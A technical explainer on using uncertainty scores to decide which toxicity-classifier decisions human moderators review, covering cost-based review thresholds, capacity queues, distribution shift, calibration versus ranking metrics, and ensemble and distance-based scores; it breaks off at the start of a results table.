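# Using uncertainty scores to choose which classifier decisions people review, and how the scores fail when the data change

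## How an uncertainty score decides what people review

Content moderation means checking what people post, or what they ask an AI system to do, against a set of rules. Classifiers do most of it. A classifier is a program that takes an item, such as a comment, and returns a probability for each possible label, here "toxic" or "not toxic". Platforms employ people to catch some of the classifiers' mistakes, but there is far too much content for people to read it all. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used a snapshot of 375 million public tweets, one day's output in September 2022. They assume a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour over an eight-hour day, so reading every tweet once would take about 470,000 moderators. A platform therefore has to choose which decisions people review, and one way is to pick those the classifier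 most likely got wrong.

Suppose a classifier gives the comment "People like you are why this town is finished," posted under a local news story, a 0.30 probability of being toxic. On its own, the classifier would leave the comment up because 0.30 is below one half. If the probability is accurate, that decision has a 30% chance of being wrong. The system then computes an uncertainty score, which should be higher when the classifier is more likely to be wrong. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the comment is toxic. This score peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. The example comment scores 0.21, which is high, so a moderator decides whether it stays up. Comments with p = 0.02 and p = 0.97 score only about 0.02 and 0.03, so the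 system leaves the first up and removes the second without anyone reading them.

The review fraction, α, is the share of all items that reviewers can handle. The coverage, 1 − α, is the share that the classifier decides alone. The selective risk is the classifier's error rate on those items, and using uncertainty scores to choose items for review is meant to lower it.

Outsiders can tell the two routes apart by their speed. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found a sharp divide in how long the social network Bluesky takes to label posts. Some labels arrive within seconds and are probably automatic, while others take hours or days, which suggests that people are involved.

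Review of AI conversations for misuse works the same way. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says that tools including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag content, which staff may then review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says people review possible threats of violence because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review, or find a violation, which may lead to a ban. Review capacity is short here too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages.

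Ranking comments by likely harm produces a different review queue from ranking them by likely error. Tonneau and colleagues simulate a harm queue, in which moderators start with tweets that have both a high hate score and high early engagement. The comment at 0.97 would sit near the front of a queue ordered by toxicity alone, but near the back of one ordered by uncertainty. Using a simulated moderator who was never wrong, Kivlichan and colleagues found that ordering by uncertainty gave a better combined result for classifier and moderator than ordering by toxicity, across the review fractions they tried, from 0.1% to 20%.

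### Two reasons for a middling probability

The 0.30 could have more than one cause. The comment may be borderline, so that people applying the guidelines would disagree about it. This is data uncertainty, and more training data does not remove it. Or the comment may contain a new insult or a deliberate misspelling that was not in the training data. This is model uncertainty, which more data can reduce. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), which covers classifiers that abstain, calls the resulting referral ambiguity rejection when the label itself is unclear and novelty rejection when training data were scarce or absent.

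A single network's probability mostly reflects data uncertainty. The network may return 0.02 for an insult it has never seen, just as it would for a remark about the weather. Such a confident error, a wrong decision with low uncertainty, does not reach the review queue. Kivlichan and colleagues include model uncertainty in the score by averaging the probability over several versions of the network before computing p(1 − p). If one version returns 0.02 and another 0.90, the average is 0.46 and the comment goes to a person. Averaging does not help if every version gives the insult a low probability.

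### When a review is worth its cost

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on classifiers that may decline to answer back to 1970. Most later work builds on a rule that C. K. Chow published that year, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states in modern form. The rule uses two costs, c_rev for a review and c_mis for an error that nobody catches. We also assume that the reviewer is always right.

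Let e be the probability that the automatic decision on an item is wrong. Deciding automatically then has an expected cost of e × c_mis. Sending the item to a person costs c_rev whatever the answer turns out to be. Review is the cheaper choice when c_rev < e × c_mis, which rearranges to

e > c_rev / c_mis.

When there are two labels and the classifier picks the more likely one, e is the smaller of p and 1 − p. One cut-off on e therefore becomes two cut-offs on p. The classifier decides the items outside them, and people review the items in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this arrangement. In that analysis, when all errors count alike, the gain from reviewing an item is also the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the items with p nearest 0.5 are reviewed first.

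For example, Tonneau and colleagues use a baseline wage of $20 an hour and a pace of 100 items an hour, so one review costs $0.20. Suppose an uncaught error costs the platform $4. That figure is invented, and in practice it is the hard one to estimate. Dividing the cost of a review by the cost of an error gives 0.05, so a person should review any item with more than a 5% chance of error.

| Probability of "toxic" | Automatic decision | Chance of error | Expected cost without review | Cost of review | Route |
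|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | leave up | 0.02 | $0.08 | $0.20 | automatic |
| 0.30 | leave up | 0.30 | $1.20 | $0.20 | review |
| 0.97 | remove | 0.03 | $0.12 | $0.20 | automatic |

The review band runs from p = 0.05 to p = 0.95. Tonneau and colleagues assume that three people read each item, because annotators agree only moderately on what counts as hate. Under that assumption, a review costs $0.60 and the band narrows to between 0.15 and 0.85.

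The two kinds of error seldom cost the same. In the general form of the rule that Franc and colleagues give, the system picks the decision with the smallest expected loss and sends the item for review if that loss exceeds c_rev. Suppose leaving up a toxic comment costs $20, removing a harmless one costs $2, and a review again costs $0.20. The system then leaves a comment up without review only if p is below 0.01, and removes one without review only if p is above 0.90. The review band is no longer symmetric, and it now includes the comment at 0.02.

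Real cost ratios can be much higher than 0.05. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied moderation by language models with human backup. They priced reviews by reviewers' time and errors by the customers a business would expect to lose, which gave a ratio of about 0.64. Under Chow's rule, a two-label classifier with accurate probabilities would then send nothing to people, because its chance of error cannot exceed 0.5. Yet their system sent 16% of items to people when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a text dataset. This is partly because a separate model estimates the chance of error, and its estimate can exceed 0.5. It is also because the cost formula adds c_mis for every missed error and subtracts c_mis for every caught one. This counts the avoided loss twice, so the break-even chance of error is half the ratio, or 0.32. Bachar and colleagues note that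 fixed costs are a simplification, since real costs vary with severity and the reviewer's expertise.

### Filling the queue by threshold or by capacity

Chow's rule sets a fixed threshold, and every item that scores above it goes to a person, however many there are. Andersen and Maalej (2022) also use a fixed threshold in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, but they set it at the point where further review brings diminishing gains in accuracy. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-sided version at Pinterest, in which a model scores only the items that simpler filters could not settle. The score is the probability that an item is low quality. Items below the threshold pass automatically and the rest go to people, who therefore review likely violations as well as doubtful cases. Pinterest picks the threshold to meet a target for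 missed low-quality items. With the new model, the share of items passing automatically rose from 20.48% to 41.99%, while the estimated miss rate fell slightly.

The alternative is to choose the number of items to review based on staff capacity. Tonneau and colleagues calculate the reviewable share, α, as moderators × items per hour × hours per day, divided by the number of reviewers per item and then by the daily volume. Five moderators who each review 100 items an hour for eight hours can cover 4,000 comments a day if each comment needs one reviewer. On a platform with 100,000 comments a day, α is 4%. The system ranks the day's comments by score and sends the top 4,000 to the moderators, whatever their scores.

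The threshold and capacity methods may select the same comments on a quiet day. Suppose that exactly 4,000 comments have more than a 5% chance of error, and that 1% of the other 96,000 decisions are wrong. On an election night, the total number of comments is the same, but 12,000 are above the 5% mark. The threshold method sends all 12,000 to the five reviewers, who can read only 4,000. The capacity method sends 4,000 and leaves the other 8,000 doubtful comments to automatic decisions. If those decisions have an average chance of error of 10%, they add 800 expected errors, and selective risk rises from 1% to 1.75%. At the prices in the example, these errors cost $3,200, while reviewing the 8,000 comments would have cost $1,600.

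A fixed threshold applies the same standard to every item, so the workload varies. A fixed capacity keeps the workload constant by letting the standard change. It also gives less warning than a fixed threshold, where a backlog is easy to notice, because the extra 800 errors are in comments that nobody reviews.

In theory, the two methods are closely related. Franc and colleagues proved that minimising cost, minimising selective risk at a guaranteed coverage, and maximising coverage at a guaranteed selective risk all lead to the same kind of strategy, which ranks items by their true expected loss and differs only in where it cuts the list. A capacity queue requires only that the score put items in the right order. Chow's threshold requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the comments with a stated 5% chance of error really are errors. This match is called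 calibration, and a score can rank items perfectly without it.

### What has to stay true in use

All of this uses numbers from past data, but moderation data change over time. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used for training or tuning and the data the classifier receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sort such shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Here, x is an item and y is its correct label.

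- **Covariate shift:** the mix of items, p(x), changes, while the correct label for any given item, p(y | x), does not. A forum about gardening opens a section on football. The rules are as before, but the classifier now meets chants, nicknames and match-day sarcasm.
- **Label shift:** the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, while the items within each label, p(x | y), look the same. A coordinated raid triples the share of toxic comments overnight, and the insults are the usual ones.
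- **Concept shift:** the correct label for the same item, p(y | x), changes, while the mix of items does not. A platform bans a phrase on Monday that it tolerated on Sunday, or a harmless word turns into a slur.

Real changes tend to mix these. Kivlichan and colleagues trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments from 2004 to 2015, then applied them to comments on news sites from 2015 to 2017. Topics and vocabulary changed, and the share of toxic comments fell from 9.6% to 2.5%.

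The method assumes that errors will concentrate among high-uncertainty items in use, as they did in testing. Andersen and Maalej assume that errors are more frequent at high uncertainty, and their tests on familiar data support this. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the small language model DistilBERT had an average confidence of 98.5% when it was right and 86.6% when it was wrong. That gap is usable, but an average of 86.6% also means that many errors came with high confidence.

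*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that tightening the cut-off never lowers accuracy among the remaining automatic decisions if and only if no band of confidence scores is more accurate than the set of all items that score above it. A platform can check this condition on last month's labelled data, but it may not hold this month. When Doku trained a system on older film ratings and tested it on newer ones, with confidence based on how many ratings the system had already seen, the condition failed as often as it did when the system abstained at random.

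## How to measure whether a score finds the errors

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 comments a day. Its classifier gets 96% of them right, so 4,000 decisions are wrong. The moderators have time to review 2,000 comments, so α is 0.02. They read the 2,000 with the highest uncertainty scores and find that the classifier was wrong on 800 of them.

That share, 800 out of 2,000 or 0.40, is what Kivlichan and colleagues call review efficiency. They use it to work out collaborative accuracy, the accuracy of the classifier and the moderators together, on the assumption that moderators are always right. A comment then ends up with the correct label in one of two ways. Either the classifier was right, which has a probability equal to its accuracy, or it was wrong and a moderator read the comment. The probability of the latter is the chance that a moderator reads the comment, α, times the chance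 that a comment in the queue is an error, which is the review efficiency. The two cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add:

collaborative accuracy = accuracy + α × review efficiency.

Here that gives 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.968. The moderators correct 800 of the 4,000 errors, or 20%.

Suppose the data shift, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.90 and review efficiency to 0.20. The moderators still read 2,000 comments, but they find only 400 of the 10,000 errors. Collaborative accuracy is 0.904, and the share of errors caught is 4%.

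| Per 100,000 comments | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Comments reviewed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors found by uncertainty | 800 (20%) | 400 (4%) |
| Errors found by random review | 80 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| Errors found by a perfect score | 2,000 (50%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Collaborative accuracy, by uncertainty | 0.968 | 0.904 |

The most important comparison is with random review. If the system picks comments at random, the share of errors in the queue equals the share among all comments, so its efficiency is 0.04 before the shift and 0.10 after it. The uncertainty score was ten times as efficient as random review before the shift and is only twice as efficient after it, a larger loss than the halving of its own efficiency suggests.

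Comparison with a perfect score shows how much of the fall comes from worse ranking. With 10,000 errors and 2,000 reviews, even a perfect score would catch only 20% of the errors. If efficiency had stayed at 0.40, the moderators would have caught 8%. So the drop in the share caught from 20% to 8% comes from having more errors for the same staff, and the further drop to 4% comes from worse ranking.

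The multiple over random also depends on α. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) reports a score that caught 72.5% of errors while flagging about 34.5% of items, 2.1 times as many errors as random deferral would catch. At that review fraction, even a perfect score would catch only 2.9 times as many, so a factor of ten is impossible.

Real moderators make mistakes. If they are wrong on a share m of the items they review, the gain in accuracy from review becomes α × (review efficiency − m). Moderators who are wrong 5% of the time would still add 0.007 to accuracy with the original queue. With a random queue, they would lower accuracy slightly because they would overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones.

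### Calibration is not ranking

A score can rank errors well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts decisions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct decisions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf(b) − acc(b)|,

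where bin b holds n_b of the N decisions. A bin with an average confidence of 0.90 in which 85% of decisions are correct has a gap of 0.05.

Suppose the example classifier is overconfident. It gives a 1% chance of error where the true figure is 5%, and 10% where it is 40%. Rescaling these numbers to their true values while keeping the comments in the same order fixes the calibration, but the same 2,000 comments still go to the moderators. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show formally that an order-preserving rescaling changes neither the set of automatic decisions nor its accuracy. They also tested temperature scaling, a common repair that divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it improved ECE for three networks but barely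 brought their ordering closer to perfect.

Rescaling does sometimes change the review queue. With more than two labels, temperature scaling can reorder items a little. Histogram binning gives every item in a bin the same score, so the choice among tied items becomes random and the queue can get worse. Rescaling also changes the queue under Chow's fixed threshold, because more or fewer comments then pass the 5% mark.

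The opposite failure is a score that is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find errors. If every comment in the example has a confidence of 0.96, ECE is zero, because 96% of decisions are correct. But all the comments are tied, so the queue is in random order and its efficiency is 0.04. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same construction with a constant of 0.6.

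In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a small model to name the food in a photograph and state its confidence. The average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 however Ferdous altered the photographs. Under most conditions the model was usually right, so ECE was low, but the stated confidence was almost no help in identifying which answers were wrong.

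Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct decision, with a tie counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In Ferdous's test on heavily downsampled photographs, the model's stated confidence scored 0.50, while the average probability it gave to the words of its answer scored 0.95. These figures rest on about eight errors, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its exact size.

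Scores that are poorly calibrated but rank errors well are also common. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports language models with high ECE whose confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Two of Kivlichan and colleagues' toxicity classifiers had very different ECEs (0.149 and 0.008) but nearly the same error-detection AUROC (0.941 and 0.939), so comparing their ECEs would not have shown which was better at selecting errors for review.

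The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being correct and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes that it rewards both calibration and ranking. A small change in the Brier score can accompany a large change in how many errors reviewers catch. The constant confidence of 0.96 has a Brier score of 0.0384. A score that gives the example's 2,000 reviewed comments a 40% chance of error and all the others 3.3% is just as well calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0358. That is about 7% better, but it lets the moderators catch ten times as many errors.

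### AUROC and AUPRC look at the whole ranking

A score with an AUROC of about 0.7 can flag many correct answers along with the errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. In a moderation system, people would have to check those correct decisions.

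Current models are often in that range. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five models that return a verdict with a probability, using them to check AI-written text for false or inconsistent statements. The models' average error-detection AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. The larger model gpt-6-sol stated a confidence of 0.9 or more for 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. Reviewing only the least confident 12% would have missed all of those errors. These numbers may not hold for toxicity, which is a different task, but the calculation is the same.

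AUROC has a weakness for small queues, because it counts every pair of errors and correct decisions, including those far below the cut-off. Consider two scores for the original 100,000 comments:

- **Score A** puts 800 errors and 1,200 correct decisions at the top, and ties everything else. Its AUROC is only 0.59. Its review efficiency is 0.40.
- **Score B** puts all 4,000 errors somewhere in the top 20,000, but in random order within that group. Its AUROC is 0.92. Its review efficiency is 0.20.

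With 2,000 reviews a day, score A catches twice as many errors. With 20,000 reviews, score B catches all of them.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is closer to what moderators experience. For error detection, precision is review efficiency and recall is the share of errors caught. The curve plots precision against recall as the review fraction grows from zero to one. Kivlichan and colleagues found that AUPRC matched performance in the queue much better than ECE or the Brier score did.

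AUPRC is harder to compare between datasets, though, because a random score gets an AUPRC equal to the error rate. When Kivlichan and colleagues tested a standard classifier on news comments instead of Wikipedia comments, its AUPRC fell from 0.405 to 0.358, while its error-detection AUROC rose from 0.923 to 0.941. But the error rate also fell, from 7.7% to 3.7%, so the AUPRC went from about five times the random baseline to almost ten times.

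### The risk-coverage curve and its area

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate of the automatic decisions at every possible review fraction. It plots selective risk against coverage as the classifier decides only the comment it is most confident about, then the top two, and so on until it decides them all. In the example, the selective risk is 4% when the classifier decides everything. At a coverage of 0.98, the classifier makes 3,200 errors in 98,000 decisions, a selective risk of 3.3%.

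The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, writes it as

AURC = (1/N) × Σ R_k,

where R_k is the error rate among the k most confident decisions. Lower is better.

AURC mixes the accuracy of the classifier with the quality of the score. A random score has the same selective risk at every coverage, so its AURC is simply the error rate: 0.04 before the shift and 0.10 after it. The score was useless both times, but AURC more than doubled. Excess AURC, or E-AURC, tries to correct for this by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ordering. It does not fully succeed, as the values for the two classifiers in the example show:

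| Classifier accuracy | Uncertainty score | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | random | 0.0400 | 0.0392 | 0.0200 |
| 0.96 | perfect | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| 0.90 | random | 0.1000 | 0.0948 | 0.0500 |
| 0.90 | perfect | 0.0052 | 0 | 0.0050 |

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) goes a step further and divides E-AURC by the gap between the AURC of a random score and that of a perfect score. A random score then gets 1 and a perfect score gets 0, whatever the classifier's accuracy.

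Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives far too much weight to a few very confident errors, a separate problem that this division does not fix. With 100 decisions, an error in the most confident one raises the selective risk at every coverage, and raises it most at low coverage, where few decisions are included. It adds about seven times as much to AURC as an error in the 50th most confident decision.

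Their alternative replaces selective risk with generalised risk, the share of *all* items that are both wrong and decided automatically. In the example that is 3,200 out of 100,000, or 0.032, which is also one minus the collaborative accuracy. AUGRC, the area under this new curve, is therefore the average error rate of the whole system across all review fractions, if reviewers are always right. The error at the top position now counts about twice as much as the one in the middle. AUGRC also has a simple formula:

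AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)².

Here acc is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC is the error-detection version. AUGRC still depends on accuracy, and Traub and colleagues want it to, because a better classifier leaves fewer errors to find. But the formula now separates the contributions of accuracy and ranking. The last term is the value of AUGRC when the uncertainty score ranks perfectly, and the rest comes from imperfect ranking.

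Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets and found that the choice of measure changed the top three on five of them. In one case on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, AURC favored one method over another that had both higher accuracy and better ranking, mostly because of four confident errors out of 446. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Toxicity labels are often disputed too, so the same thing could plausibly happen with them, but this experiment did not include text.

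*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps E-AURC as its main measure because E-AURC emphasises confident errors. The choice made little difference in that work, as the two measures ranked methods in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

A more basic problem for a platform with a fixed number of moderators is that both areas average over every coverage from zero to one, while the example platform works at 0.98. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a method can have the better area and still do worse at the coverage in use. Traub and colleagues suggest taking the area over only the relevant range. Review efficiency at the actual α is simpler still, and it is the number needed for the staffing decision. The areas are more useful to researchers who do not know what capacity a future user will have.

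### When harmful comments are rare

Most of these measures count every error alike, which is a problem when one label is rare. If 2.5% of comments are toxic, a program that leaves every comment up has an accuracy of 0.975, higher than the example classifier's, even though it catches no toxic comments.

The effect appeared in real data when the standard classifier was applied to news comments. Its accuracy rose from 0.923 to 0.963, but its AUROC for telling toxic comments from harmless ones fell from 0.973 to 0.780. Toxic comments were much rarer on the news sites, and high accuracy is easier to reach when nearly every comment is harmless. Collaborative accuracy has the same problem, so Kivlichan and colleagues prefer a collaborative AUC, which assumes that moderators correct the reviewed comments and then measures how well the combined system separates toxic from harmless comments across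 all decision thresholds.

Liu and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive items a model finds and the share of negative items it passes. The program that leaves everything up would score 50%. But models with the same balanced accuracy can make very different errors. On a task of spotting claims that a source document did not support, two models each scored about 82.7%. One missed 31.5% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while the other missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

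*UtilityBench* (2026) proves the corresponding result for AURC, that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even though one system's errors cost more. Suppose again that leaving up a toxic comment costs $20 and removing a harmless one costs $2. The 800 errors that the moderators corrected would have cost $16,000 if they were all missed toxic comments and $1,600 if all were wrongful removals. Review efficiency is 0.40 either way, so it makes sense to report the two kinds of error separately.

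### Unfamiliar comments are not always errors

Some scores are designed to detect inputs unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Such a score should be high for these inputs even when the classifier labels them correctly, whereas an error-detection score should be high when the classifier is wrong.

A score can detect unfamiliar comments perfectly and still be barely better than random review at finding the classifier's errors. When the gardening forum opens a football section, "What a save!" is unfamiliar, but the classifier correctly leaves it up. The classifier may still miss an insult about someone's roses, even though that kind of comment is familiar. If a score picks out exactly the 2,000 football comments, and the classifier is right on 95% of them, only 5% of the comments sent for review are errors. The score's efficiency is then 0.05, compared with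 0.04 for random review.

Gogulapati tested one such score on familiar CIFAR-10 images. It measured how far an image's internal representation lay from the average for its predicted class, a simple version of a method developed mostly for out-of-distribution detection. Its error-detection AUROC was 0.822, against 0.923 for the network's ordinary confidence, and adding it to two confidence-based scores made them worse. The experiment used one network and one dataset, and did not test how well the distance detected unfamiliar images. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, compared many measures across tasks and found that those meant to capture model uncertainty had limitations on unfamiliar data, where one would hope to rely on them.

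A system can use one score to detect misclassifications and another to detect outliers. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates such pairs of scores, each with its own threshold, on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar items. Its measure uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result look worse. The result is therefore an optimistic bound, because a platform has to set its thresholds before it knows which decisions were wrong.

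## Scores from outputs, ensembles and internal features

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The uncertainty scores that need the least computation are calculated from these numbers. In the formulas below, a higher value means a less certain decision, and z_(1) and z_(2) are the two largest logits.

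| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − max_k p_k |
| Logit margin | −(z_(1) − z_(2)) |
| Entropy | −Σ_k p_k log p_k |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(z_k) |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the probability of the chosen label, the margin uses the two highest probabilities, and entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the labels. Energy is close to minus the largest logit, so it depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

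With three or more labels, MSP, entropy and the margin can disagree about which decision is less certain. Suppose a platform sorts comments into "fine", "insult" and "threat". Comment A gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and comment B gets 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. B is less certain by MSP and entropy, but A is less certain by the margin because its top two labels are nearly tied. Doubling every logit leaves both predicted labels unchanged but raises the top probability to 0.51 for A and 0.63 for B, so MSP, like the margin, now ranks A as less certain.

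Temperature scaling can reorder a review queue. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, prove that the rankings by maximum softmax probability (MSP) and by entropy both approach the ranking by margin as the multiplier on the logits grows. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that temperature scaling leaves the MSP ranking unchanged, but this is guaranteed only when there are two labels.

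### With two labels, most of these scores give the same queue

A toxicity classifier has two labels and one free number, the probability p that the comment is toxic. Let d = |p − ½| be the distance of p from one half. Then:

- MSP is 1 − max(p, 1 − p) = ½ − d.
- The score p(1 − p) is ¼ − d².
- The gap between the logits is log[(½ + d) / (½ − d)].
- Entropy is −(½ + d) log(½ + d) − (½ − d) log(½ − d). Its derivative with respect to d is −log[(½ + d) / (½ − d)], which is negative whenever d is above zero.

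MSP uncertainty, p(1 − p), entropy and the gap between the logits all depend on p only through d. As d grows, the first three strictly fall and the gap strictly rises, so all four put comments in the same review order, starting with the smallest d. Moderators therefore get the same comments at any review fraction, and a platform that tests entropy against MSP on a toxic/not-toxic classifier is comparing two identical queues.

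The proof doesn't cover energy, because adding 5 to both logits lowers the energy by 5 without changing p. That doesn't make energy useful for choosing which comments to review. Many two-label classifiers compute a single logit z for "toxic" and fix the other label's logit at zero. Energy is then −log(1 + exp(z)), which equals log(1 − p), so a queue sorted from highest energy to lowest starts with the comments least likely to be toxic.

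To get a different queue from a two-label classifier, a platform needs information that p does not contain. It can get some from other versions of the network or from the network's internal features.

### Averaging over several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The system runs each comment through all of them and averages their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on after training, so each pass of the same comment goes through a slightly different network, and the system averages the probabilities from the passes.

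Write p_m for the probability from member m, p̄ for the average, and H for entropy. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + [H(p̄) − average of H(p_m)].

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is high when the individual members' own predictions are uncertain, which points to data uncertainty. The bracket measures disagreement between members, which points to model uncertainty. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) computes the disagreement this way from 20 dropout passes of an image classifier. The table shows the calculation for three comments and two members, using base-2 logarithms so that entropy runs from 0 to 1.

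| Comment | Members' probabilities | Average | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline remark | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| New insult, one member misses it | 0.02, 0.90 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| New insult, both miss it | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The total is the better score for ordering a review queue. If the averages are accurate, the first two comments are about equally likely to be misclassified, so both belong near the front. Ordering by disagreement would put the borderline comment at the back, level with the third comment. The ensemble members are all confidently wrong about the third comment, so no formula applied to their outputs can detect the error.

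By the same two-label proof, MSP, entropy and p(1 − p) all give the same queue when computed from the ensemble's average probability, p̄. An ensemble can therefore change a queue ordered by total uncertainty only if p̄ differs from a single network's p.

A ten-member ensemble needs ten times the training, memory and computing of a single model. To score 100,000 comments a day, it must run a million passes. Dropout avoids the extra training and memory but still needs repeated passes. An ensemble whose members share most of the network needs fewer resources. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes one copy of BERT, a language model widely used for classifying text, and trains three small classifiers on top of it. On film-review sentiment, this reduced ensemble did best overall, while dropout improved only the detection of unfamiliar text. Members that share a backbone probably also fail on many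 of the same inputs.

Disagreement values also mean different things under different methods. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, with deep ensembles and dropout on shifted tabular data. Each method gave the highest model uncertainty on a different dataset, so a disagreement threshold tuned for one method would not carry over to another.

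### Distance from familiar examples

Just before its last layer, a network represents each comment as a vector of features, h(x), with 768 numbers in the standard version of BERT. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far this vector lies from the training comments:

1. Run the training comments through the network and compute the mean vector μ_c for each label c.
2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all labels, which records how widely the features vary around those means and which of them vary together.
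3. For a new comment, compute the distance to the nearest mean:

U(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ puts the features on a common scale. When the features are uncorrelated, a displacement of 3 along one of them adds 9 to the score if that feature's standard deviation is 1, but 0.09 if it is 10.

The distance score is high for comments unlike anything in the training data, so it captures model uncertainty. It needs one pass through the model and a little arithmetic per comment, but setting it up requires the training data. It handles ambiguity poorly, because a kind of remark that is common in the training data but often divides annotators can have a small distance and a high error rate.

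A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) makes a classifier's uncertainty depend on how far an input is from the training data, through two changes to a single network. The first limits how much a layer can stretch or compress differences between inputs, so that dissimilar comments keep dissimilar internal representations. The second replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance σ² grows as an input moves away from the training data. A common approximation then divides the logit by √(1 + πσ²/8), which moves the probability towards one half. A logit of −3.9 normally gives a probability of 0.02, but with a variance of 20 it gives 0.21, and the comment has a good chance of being reviewed.

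| Method | Uncertainty it captures | Extra training | Work per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, margin, entropy | mostly data | none | one pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | both | none, if training used dropout | one pass per sample |
| Deep ensemble | both | one full network per member | one pass per member |
| Mahalanobis distance | model | one run over the training data | one pass and a distance |
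| SNGP | both | retraining a modified network | one pass and a variance |

### The CoToMoD experiment

Kivlichan and colleagues compared most of these methods on toxic comments in 2021, using their benchmark CoToMoD. The design is still instructive, although the language models are old. They trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments and used it unchanged on the news comments. The five methods were plain BERT, dropout with ten passes, an ensemble of ten BERTs, SNGP and an ensemble of SNGPs. Each method gave a probability p that a comment was toxic, which they used to order the comments by toxicity, p, or by uncertainty, p(1 − p). The results below are averages over ten runs with the standard training loss. Each cell gives the Wikipedia figure, then the news figure.

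| Method | AUROC for toxicity | Error-detection AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
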